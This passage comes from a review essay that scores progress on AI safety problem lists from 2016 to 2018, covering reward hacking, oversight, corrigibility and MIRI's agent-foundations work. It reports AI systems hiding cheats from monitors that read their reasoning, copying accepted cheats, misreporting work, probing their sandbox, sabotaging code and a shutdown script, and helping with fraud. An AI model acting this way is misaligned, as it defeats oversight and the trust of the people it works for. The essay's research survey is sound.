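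Google produced a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details of this run, which was small and not part of any production model. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheats rose in line with the signs in the solutions, the number of unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheats about as often as at the start.

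Cheating can also spread between agents that never train together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

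Catching the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected code showed them how to pass the test, which no honest solution could do. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat within three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated.

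Some results are encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated. Vaid notes that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and that in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself. The study therefore shows that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

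Reward hacking is clearly still open, but researchers have the kind of test bed that Amodei and colleagues wanted. *Steering RL Training*, for instance, compares remedies on a small model that learns within about 100 training steps to overwrite the function that checks its code. Amodei and colleagues also predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments became more complex, and they seem to have been right. This makes the problem unlike a mathematical conjecture, which does not get harder while people work on it.

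### Scalable oversight

The robot's owner knows which objects to keep but cannot check every item the robot throws away. Amodei and colleagues suggested studying a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward only occasionally. They proposed starting with simple control tasks in which the reward is visible in 10% of attempts, then moving to Atari games, and finally to tasks in which a person gives the rewards.

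Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", helped run a 2017 experiment in which people watched pairs of short clips of an agent and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on those predictions. Agents trained this way learned to play several Atari games, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with less than an hour of a person's time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. AI companies later used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

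If the question was how to train a useful agent with little human attention, the method clearly works. But Amodei and colleagues also wanted the robot to respect people's wishes even though they can seldom check whether it has. A model trained on human approval learns to do what people approve of, which can include mistakes they don't notice. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that such training made a language model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

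This led to the question of how people can supervise an AI system whose work they can't judge for themselves. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The advantage may depend on the debaters' extra information, because Zachary Kenton and colleagues found mixed results the same year on tasks where judges could see everything the debaters could.

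Another line of work uses weak AI models as stand-ins for human supervisors. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model and measured

share of gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

The strong model's score is what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the weak model's labels 84%, training has recovered 80% of the gap. In the experiment, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks when the training method reinforced its own confident answers. The simplest method rarely recovered more than 20% on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task that matters most for training assistants.

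In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how oversight weakens as the system being checked becomes more capable than its overseer. They used the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points in eleven games. When the system had that lead, overseers succeeded in 52% of debates but in only 10% of attempts to find a hidden flaw in computer code.

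Weaker models can still be useful monitors. Baker and colleagues found that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model cheating by reading its reasoning. This works only if the reasoning shows evidence of the misconduct. *Why do models task game* describes models that misreport their work, though their reasoning often contains nothing more suspicious than a plan to summarise what they have done.

Scalable oversight is best classed as contested. Like Hilbert's 5th problem, it has a successful answer if read narrowly but none yet if read more broadly.

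### Safe exploration

Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five. Engineers could already program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground, but they could not foresee every danger for an agent that runs a power grid. A common approach is to give the agent a cost as well as a reward, and a limit d on the cost:

maximise the expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

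The agent still has to find out which actions are costly, so it may exceed the limit while it learns. Such mistakes are harmless in simulation, if the simulator is accurate. Amodei and colleagues asked for a varied suite of simulated dangers, and in 2019 he and two OpenAI colleagues released Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards.

The problem of safe exploration changed once language models replaced agents that began with no knowledge. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. A language model learns from text first, so it doesn't need to put a wet mop in a socket to learn that this is dangerous. Most of its later training takes place on isolated computers.

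Some of the new difficulties come from too little exploration. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned the 2017 gridworlds into text for language models. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before finding the safe one. Further reinforcement learning did not correct this in models of several sizes, nor did prompts that encouraged exploration.

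Isolation also has to hold, and some of the models in Gui's study probed the edges of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they ran. Gui points out that on an ordinary developer's computer the same commands could have reached private files and passwords. The July test of Claude Mythos 5 ran with internet access. What a model learns in training can also be dangerous. According to *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning in 2026 because of the behaviour it was teaching models. That concern is mostly about behaviour that lasts beyond training, whereas the 2016 problem was about damage during exploration.

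Safe exploration has mostly moved to robotics and control engineering, where a machine can still do physical damage while it learns. One could also call the problem dissolved for language models, since it was posed for agents that start without knowing what is dangerous. Whether we classify it as moved or dissolved, it adds nothing to the score.

### Distributional shift

A system trained on data from one distribution, p₀, may have to work with data from another, p*. Amodei and colleagues wanted such a system to usually perform well on the new data and to detect when it was performing badly.

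A standard correction is to weight each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in training. If noisy recordings make up 1% of a speech system's training data but 50% of its input in use, each noisy recording counts 50 times. This fails if the training data contain no noisy recordings. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which nobody can check without labelled examples from the new setting. Theorists agree that no method can guarantee good performance on new data without some assumption about how the data change.

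Engineers have reduced the problem by training systems on so much varied data that fewer inputs are new to them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had suggested a speech system as a test case. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. It matched the score on a standard test of a system trained only on that test's kind of data, and made about 55% fewer errors than that system on other collections of speech.

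Systems are still poor at detecting their own errors. *Why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more often on agent tasks also tend to more often invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use software that does not exist.

Adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to make a system fail, are the hardest case because the attacker looks for whatever the training missed. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. Defences have kept failing against attackers who know about them. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although attack success rates for most had originally been reported as near zero.

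Research on distributional shift also led to a successor problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but the goal its designers intended does not. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that had learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. The course slides *Reasoning & Reward Hacking* (2025) list goal misgeneralisation as a type of reward hacking, but it fits better under distributional shift because the reward in training was correct.

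In Vaid's experiments, a model that seldom cheated alone cheated in nearly every case after it had seen a cheat that was accepted, so a safety test of the model alone would have given the wrong idea of how it behaves in a team. The problem of distributional shift remains open, although ordinary accuracy has improved greatly.

### The objection that the list was too narrow

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and argues that the list leaves out much of what goes wrong.

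Their main cases for safe exploration are two fatal car crashes in which people did not use an available safety mechanism. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator, who should have intervened, was distracted by a phone. Managers had a way to check on operators but rarely used it, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a 2016 crash, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could have taken over but relied too much on the system.

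On side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss a competition Netflix held to improve its recommendations. Netflix released customers' viewing records for the competition, which led to a lawsuit over privacy. The harm came from the company's decision, not from an agent's actions. Raji and Dobbe add that the makers of a system may knowingly accept harm to people with less power.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of scalable oversight with a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general, and it could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer. Raji and Dobbe suggest that machine learning may have been the wrong tool for this task.

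These cases show that a technical solution would not be enough to make AI systems safe, but they are weaker evidence that the five problems were badly chosen. Both cars misread what was in front of them, a kind of failure that the fifth problem covers, and Raji and Dobbe do not re-examine that problem. A car that had recognised the woman in time might have saved her despite the poor safety culture. Amodei and colleagues also limited their list on purpose, and named privacy, fairness, security and policy as related subjects that deserved work of their own.

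The test of Claude Mythos 5 supports both sides. The model's conduct was a technical failure, but people had also decided to run the test with internet access and with the model's safeguards against cyberattacks turned off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). Dobbe continued the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

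The list has technical gaps as well. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that sabotaged code or helped with fraud, behavior that none of the five problems clearly covers. A score for the list therefore measures how well researchers have solved those five problems, and a perfect score would not have meant that AI systems were safe.

### The scores

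After ten and a half years, researchers have solved none of the five problems, and one is contested. The strict score is 0%, and the lenient score, which counts the contested one, is 20%.

Solving none of the five problems by a strict standard is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem. If each problem had a 1% chance of being solved each year, the old rate for mathematical problems, the chance of solving none of the five in this time would be about 59%. Even at 5% a year, it would be about 7%. Ten years after Hilbert's lecture, mathematicians had finished only one of the nine problems that now count as solved.

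Researchers have made much more progress on the experiments that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed than on the problems themselves. They have run at least some of the experiments for every problem, so neglect does not explain the low scores. Most of the experiments could succeed in a toy world or on a single task, but a solution has to keep working as systems become more capable.

| Problem | Proposed experiments | Fate | Strict | Lenient |
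|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Done in toy worlds, not in real applications | Open | 0 | 0 |
| Reward hacking | Done, with many kinds of test | Open | 0 | 0 |
| Scalable oversight | Largely done by 2017 | Contested | 0 | 1 |
| Safe exploration | Done in simulation | Moved | 0 | 0 |
| Distributional shift | Done for accuracy, only partly for knowing when a system is wrong | Open | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

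## What became of the mathematical alignment problems posed from 2014 to 2018

The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" have no clear point at which they count as solved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took a more mathematical approach. Its researchers asked questions about idealised agents, hoping that theorems would settle at least some of them. Between 2014 and 2018 they published three lists of such problems, which should be easier to judge as solved or unsolved.

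### The three lists

MIRI announced the first list in December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, along with six supporting papers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) poses 14 technical problems and one philosophical one. The problems concern how a machine should learn about a world that contains it, choose between actions, handle uncertainty about mathematics, trust machines smarter than itself, accept correction and learn what people value.

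Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with theory by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut works. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of agents in general before anyone built a machine smarter than people, since testers cannot check for strategies they have never imagined. In one of their examples, a program meant to evolve an oscillator turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers.

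In July 2016 MIRI's *New paper* announced a second list, on which the institute planned to spend about half its time. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) ask how to train a system that will:

- notice when its training data leave a question unanswered
- imitate people who are doing difficult tasks
- help an overseer to judge its work
- pursue goals about the world instead of goals about its own sensors
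- learn concepts that exclude odd borderline cases
- cause few side effects
- stop when it has more or less achieved a goal
- have no incentive to deceive people or compete with them for resources

Several of these overlap with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had appeared a month earlier, but Taylor and colleagues set a higher standard. They wanted guarantees such as "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, and rejected any solution that would fail once the system learned enough to get around it.

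The third list comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which first appeared online in 2018. The paper begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every world a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It stands outside those worlds, like someone playing a video game, and is larger than any of them. A real agent is part of its world, smaller than it, and made of parts that can change or work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant thought nobody understood, even in theory, how such an agent should reason, and named ten major open problems.

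### Logical uncertainty

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies that it is. The rules of probability require at least as much confidence in what a statement implies as in the statement itself, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners who haven't calculated the digit can't be that sure.

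*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. A trader is a rule for buying and selling at each day's prices. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader whose rule a computer can work out efficiently (in polynomial time) exploits it.

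For example, suppose a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents, and exactly one will pay $1. The trader makes 20 cents without knowing what the statement means. If the market kept offering such bargains, the trader's winnings would grow without limit, so a market that meets the criterion must eventually make the two prices add up to about $1.

A similar argument applies to the digits of π. If claims that some far-off digit is a 7 kept selling for 15 cents, a trader could keep selling them, pay out on only about one in ten, and make an average of 5 cents per claim. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

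Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that sets such prices. It combines all the efficient traders into one firm, with ever smaller budgets for traders further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the firm can never make more than a dollar. If a trader could exploit the market, the firm's winnings would be unlimited, so no trader can.

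Suitable prices always exist because traders have to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. This also avoids the paradox posed by the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents", which would have no stable price if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list 12 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted in a reasoner that is not logically omniscient, some of them since 1950. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these properties, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and the other ten follow from those two.

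A computer can run the algorithm in principle, but it is impractical. It finds prices by brute force, and most of its good properties appear only in the long run. Nobody can calculate how long that is. A computable upper bound on the time a theorem's price takes to approach $1 would give a method for deciding which statements have proofs, and no such method exists.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their result a partial solution and leave four questions open. The first is how to make the method efficient, and the second is how to direct it towards a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The third is how to reason sensibly about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. The fourth is how someone who invents a new theory should count evidence that was already known, as the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was long before Einstein developed general relativity.

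### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game will end up close to an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player starts by giving some probability to the strategies the others actually use. But each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend on their beliefs about it. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best responses of players who believe that everyone's strategy comes from that set.

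Small sets of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects to face a strategy from this set will do best by playing another from it. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may lie outside the set.

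*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced a year earlier. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then do the opposite. The oracle says yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed.

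With a reflective oracle, players can reason about others who are reasoning about them. No computer can run one exactly, but a program can produce better and better approximations. At any point, nobody can tell how close the program has come.

The title of the 2016 paper turned out to be premature. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) reported that the earlier paper had not stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly. It had concentrated on players who do not know the rules of the game, and used a different method of choosing actions for them. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, supplied the missing proof for known games and improved the other proofs. Someone who scored the question too early would have marked it solved for the wrong reason, as with Hilbert's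 21st problem.

The grain of truth problem now counts as solved and is the clearest success in this area. The solution covers only part of what Demski and Garrabrant wanted, because an agent that uses a reflective oracle still has far more computing power than anything real. Later in 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applied an idea related to reflective oracles to agents that are part of the world they predict.

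### Decision theory

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it knows its own program, it may be able to work out which it will take. It then has to ask what would happen if it took the other, even though that is logically impossible.

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go. Their agent looks for proofs about what each choice would earn, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this earns more. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The agent can reason as follows:

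1. If P has a proof, I will find it and take the $5.
2. I will then get $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. I will not take the $10, and in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. So the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P. So the agent, given enough time, finds a proof of P and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, because taking the $5 makes P true.

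Other difficulties arise when an agent meets a copy of itself. Two identical programs playing a prisoner's dilemma will make the same move, so both do better if they cooperate. Under standard causal decision theory, each should defect, since its move cannot physically affect the other's. Soares and Fallenstein ask what an agent should do if the other program is written in a different language, or matches the agent's choices only 98% of the time.

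In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 each time she has one, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says ½ and she loses only 25 cents, so under updateless decision theory she hides even a low card.

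Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017, tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in copies of itself and in other people's accurate predictions of what it will do.

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill objected to functional decision theory with an example in which you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, which you can see. An almost perfect predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box, even though the bomb will kill you. The theory's defenders reply that people who would take the left-hand box almost never find a bomb there, so they save $100 nearly every time. The two sides disagree about whether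 to judge an act by its results in the situation you are in or to judge the whole policy behind it.

Philosophers disagree even about much simpler cases, such as Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if she expected you to leave the open one. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of respondents favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking only the closed one.

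Each new theory also has an unsolved technical problem. Applying functional decision theory requires knowing what would be true if a program gave an output it does not give, and nobody has a satisfactory account of that. Updateless theory assumes that the agent could foresee every possibility at the start, which no agent smaller than its world can do. In 2023 Dai argued that his own theory shows decision theory to be more puzzling than ever.

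### Accepting shutdown

Corrigibility means that an AI system does not resist people's attempts to correct it. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong reduced it to a small problem about a button. They wanted a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, such that an agent that maximises the expected score:

1. shuts down if someone presses the button
2. does not try to prevent people from pressing it
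3. does not try to get it pressed
4. builds only new agents that also obey it
5. otherwise does its normal job well

Scoring the agent on its job if nobody presses the shutdown button, and on shutting down if somebody does, is the obvious idea, but it gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed unless both are worth the same. If the job is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 3, the agent will give up as much as 7 points to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 12, the agent will try to get the button pressed. Making both worth 10 works only until something changes the value of the job.

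Armstrong's proposal, called utility indifference, recalculates the balance each time. If someone presses the button, the agent also receives

bonus = expected score for the job if nobody presses − expected score for shutting down if somebody does

In the first example the bonus is 7, so the agent expects 10 points whether or not someone presses the button, and it has no reason to try to influence which happens. But because the bonus makes up for anything the agent loses when someone presses the button, the agent plans as if nobody ever will. It will disconnect the button to save a little electricity, and for the same reason it is willing to build new agents without one.

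The simplest version can also fail the third condition. Suppose a factory is equally likely to be worth 10 points or 2, so the agent expects 6. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the factory is worth 2, then the factory is always worth 10 when nobody presses the button. The agent's expected score rises from 6 to 10, although the factory is no better. Soares and Fallenstein describe utility indifference as only a partial solution.

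Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a different approach in 2016, modelling a robot that is unsure what people want. Suppose an action has an equal chance of being worth 10 points or −8 to the robot's owner. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average. If the robot waits for an owner who will switch it off in the bad case, the average is 5, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. The argument depends on the robot's doubt and on the owner's good judgement. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that the robot can lose its reason to obey if its programmers made a mistake in its beliefs about what people want.

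In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley showed why the problem is so hard to solve. He proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will sacrifice. One of the conditions is that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Thornley therefore proposes agents that prefer one outcome to another only when they run for equally long in both. Such an agent would rather make ten widgets than nine before a shutdown at noon, but has no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight.

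This lack of preference differs from Armstrong's exact balance, which a tiny change can tip. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music will probably still be undecided if the law firm offers an extra $10. Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents in simple gridworlds to behave roughly this way, but have not shown that the method works for a system as capable as today's language models.

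In 2025 Aran Nayebi announced what he called the first complete formal solution to corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off. His agent has five aims in strict order of priority: obeying people, keeping its off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing its job. He proved that it will rarely violate the higher-priority aims, even over many steps and when it creates other agents. The proof assumes that someone can measure each aim accurately, but honesty and low impact are hard to measure. Nayebi also proved that no general method can tell whether an agent will ever become disobedient after an attacker has changed its program.

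The 2015 shutdown problem is therefore contested. Thornley's theorems suggest that no ordinary utility function will solve it, while Nayebi offers one that works under strong assumptions. The wider question of what kind of reasoning makes an agent welcome correction remains open, and it now matters in practice. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

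### Agents that trust their successors

An AI system that improves itself has to judge whether the improved version will be safe. It can't predict everything the improved version will do, because a system it could fully predict would not be smarter than it is. It therefore has to trust the improved version's reasoning in general.

Löb's theorem limits how far an agent that relies on formal proofs can trust itself or its successors. Suppose a system could prove, for every statement, that "if I can prove it, it is true". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every statement, including 1 = 2. A consistent agent therefore cannot prove that its own reasoning is reliable, or that a successor that reasons the same way is reliable. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

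Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013, and with Fallenstein they found several ways round it in simplified settings. One danger was that an agent might trust its successors too much. For example, an agent that has to press a button at some point can reason that its successor will press it, and so not press it itself. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

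Logical induction avoids the obstacle for beliefs. A logical inductor gives a claim a probability of about 90% or more, conditional on its later giving that claim a probability above 90%. It therefore treats its later probabilities as better than its present ones. In their 2018 survey, *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter called the model "impressive" and singled out this feature.

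But a logical inductor only forms beliefs, and the later beliefs it trusts come from the same algorithm run for longer. An agent that builds a successor has to trust a different program, which will act on its own beliefs and may have slightly different goals. Nobody has proved a comparable result for that case, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed the problem two years after logical induction appeared.

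### The scores

The table scores all 15 problems on the 2014 list as of 5 December 2026.

| Problem | Question in brief | Fate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised induction | What must an agent learn about a world that contains it? | Open | There are only partial models |
| Ontology identification | How can one find goals about, say, diamonds in a model of the world that uses other concepts? | Open | Theorems cover special cases |
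| Theory of counterfactuals | What would happen if the agent acted differently? | Open | No theory has wide support |
| Logical counterfactuals | What would follow for other programs? | Open | The five-and-ten problem remains |
| Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate consistent beliefs about logic? | Contested | Logical induction does so, but with no limit on the time |
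| Logical priors | Which probabilities should it start with? | Contested | The same |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason about smarter ones? | Open | There are only partial results |
| Löbian obstacle | How can it trust similar reasoners? | Contested | Logical induction does this for beliefs but not for actions |
| Corrigibility | What reasoning makes an agent accept correction? | Open | There is no accepted definition |
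| Utility indifference | Can a utility function make an agent neutral about switching goals? | Contested | Proposed solutions need strong assumptions |
| Domesticity | How can an agent have a low impact? | Open | It is the problem of side effects |
| Multi-level world-models | How can an agent learn to describe a world at several levels? | Open | There is no general method |
| Ambiguity identification | What do the training data leave unclear? | Moved | It is now part of machine learning |
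| Operator modelling | How can an agent learn a person's preferences? | Moved | It is now part of machine learning |
| Normative uncertainty | What should one do when unsure what is right? | Open | Philosophers disagree |

The strict score is 0 out of 15, and the lenient score is 4 out of 15, or 27%. Someone who went only by the wording could count the two problems about logical uncertainty as solved, which would raise the strict score to 2 out of 15, or 13%. At 1% a year, the old rate for well-known mathematical conjectures, the chance of solving none of 15 problems in 12 years is about 16%, so even the strict score doesn't show that these researchers were slower than mathematicians.

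The 2016 list does no better, with a strict score of 0 out of 8. The best candidate for a point under lenient scoring is imitating people, which language models learned to do very well, though without the guarantees that Taylor and colleagues wanted. Progress came mostly from companies trying to build useful products.

None of the ten major problems in *Embedded Agency* has been solved either, and eight of them were already on the 2014 list in some form. One of the two new problems is how to keep an agent from accidentally creating smaller agents with goals of their own. The other is how to combine updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty, which counts as a successor question because logical induction made it much more precise. The turnover share after four years is 20% (2 of 10).

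Researchers settled the grain of truth problem in 2025 and made progress on some of the others. For example, John Wentworth and David Lorell gave conditions that year under which one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's, which bears on ontology identification. The AI systems that proved many famous conjectures in 2026 seem to have had little effect on MIRI's lists. One likely reason is that most of the entries require a good definition rather than a proof of a known statement. Lean can check a theorem about counterfactuals, but not whether the theorem defines them in the right way.

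### Were the solved parts only the easy ones?

A sceptic can say that MIRI's researchers solved the tractable parts and left the parts that matter for safety unsolved. Soares and Fallenstein openly chose problems on which they thought immediate progress was possible. Logical induction shows how a reasoner with unlimited time should form beliefs, while a real AI system has to form them quickly and act on them. The solution to the grain of truth problem describes players that no computer can run.

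Defenders of this research reply that mathematicians usually make progress by making part of a vague question precise. Nobody could settle Hilbert's 10th problem until Turing and others had defined computation, and Artin's reciprocity law answered only part of the 9th. Demski and Garrabrant compare themselves to a theorist whose abstract model is too idealized for any computer to run. A programmer dismisses the model for that reason, but the theorist is using it to understand something that also matters for programs people do run.

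The history of logical induction partly supports the reply. Other people had asked for most of the 12 properties decades before, so its inventors did not simply choose convenient criteria and then claim success. Reflective oracles also led to further work, first on the grain of truth problem and then on models of agents that are part of their world.

But this reply does not fully answer a worry about safety. Shannon's tree of moves became useful because programmers built chess computers that searched part of it. Companies, by contrast, built language models without any theory of ideal agents, and no one seems to have used a logical inductor to make a real system safer. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested testing a simplified version in a limited area, with a small set of fast traders, and said that whether it would work was an empirical question. The partial solutions are good evidence that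 this was a productive branch of mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it brought safe AI systems closer.

### MIRI's verdict and the people who carried on

By the end of 2017 MIRI had largely set aside its machine-learning list, after most of the people who wrote it had moved on. It had also begun a new line of research, which it kept mostly private. In its December 2020 strategy update, MIRI reported that this research had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the institute's main effort. Garrabrant's team was still working on agent foundations at the time, so the update was not a verdict on that work, though people sometimes quote it as one. In 2021 Garrabrant published a new mathematical approach to inferring the order of events from data.

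The January 2024 update was more sweeping. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, so it prioritized policy and public communication, and wanted governments to halt the development of more powerful AI systems. Its agent foundations team left later that year. MIRI's judgement was more about speed than about the mathematics. Even a field that solves problems as fast as mathematicians did before 2026 needs about 70 years to solve half of a list, and MIRI did not expect to have nearly that long.

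Others still think the problems are worth solving. Demski has continued to study how agents can trust their successors. Since 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that are too small to describe their world completely. Such an agent works with sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst case in each set, so it can learn some features of the world without a full model of it. Researchers had complained for years, mostly without proof, that AIXI cannot understand a world that contains it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state these failures precisely and prove that they occur.

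## How the newer alignment lists compare with the older ones

Since 2018 alignment researchers have published many more problem lists, most of them about large language models, which were still primitive when the older lists appeared. These eight are among the most prominent:

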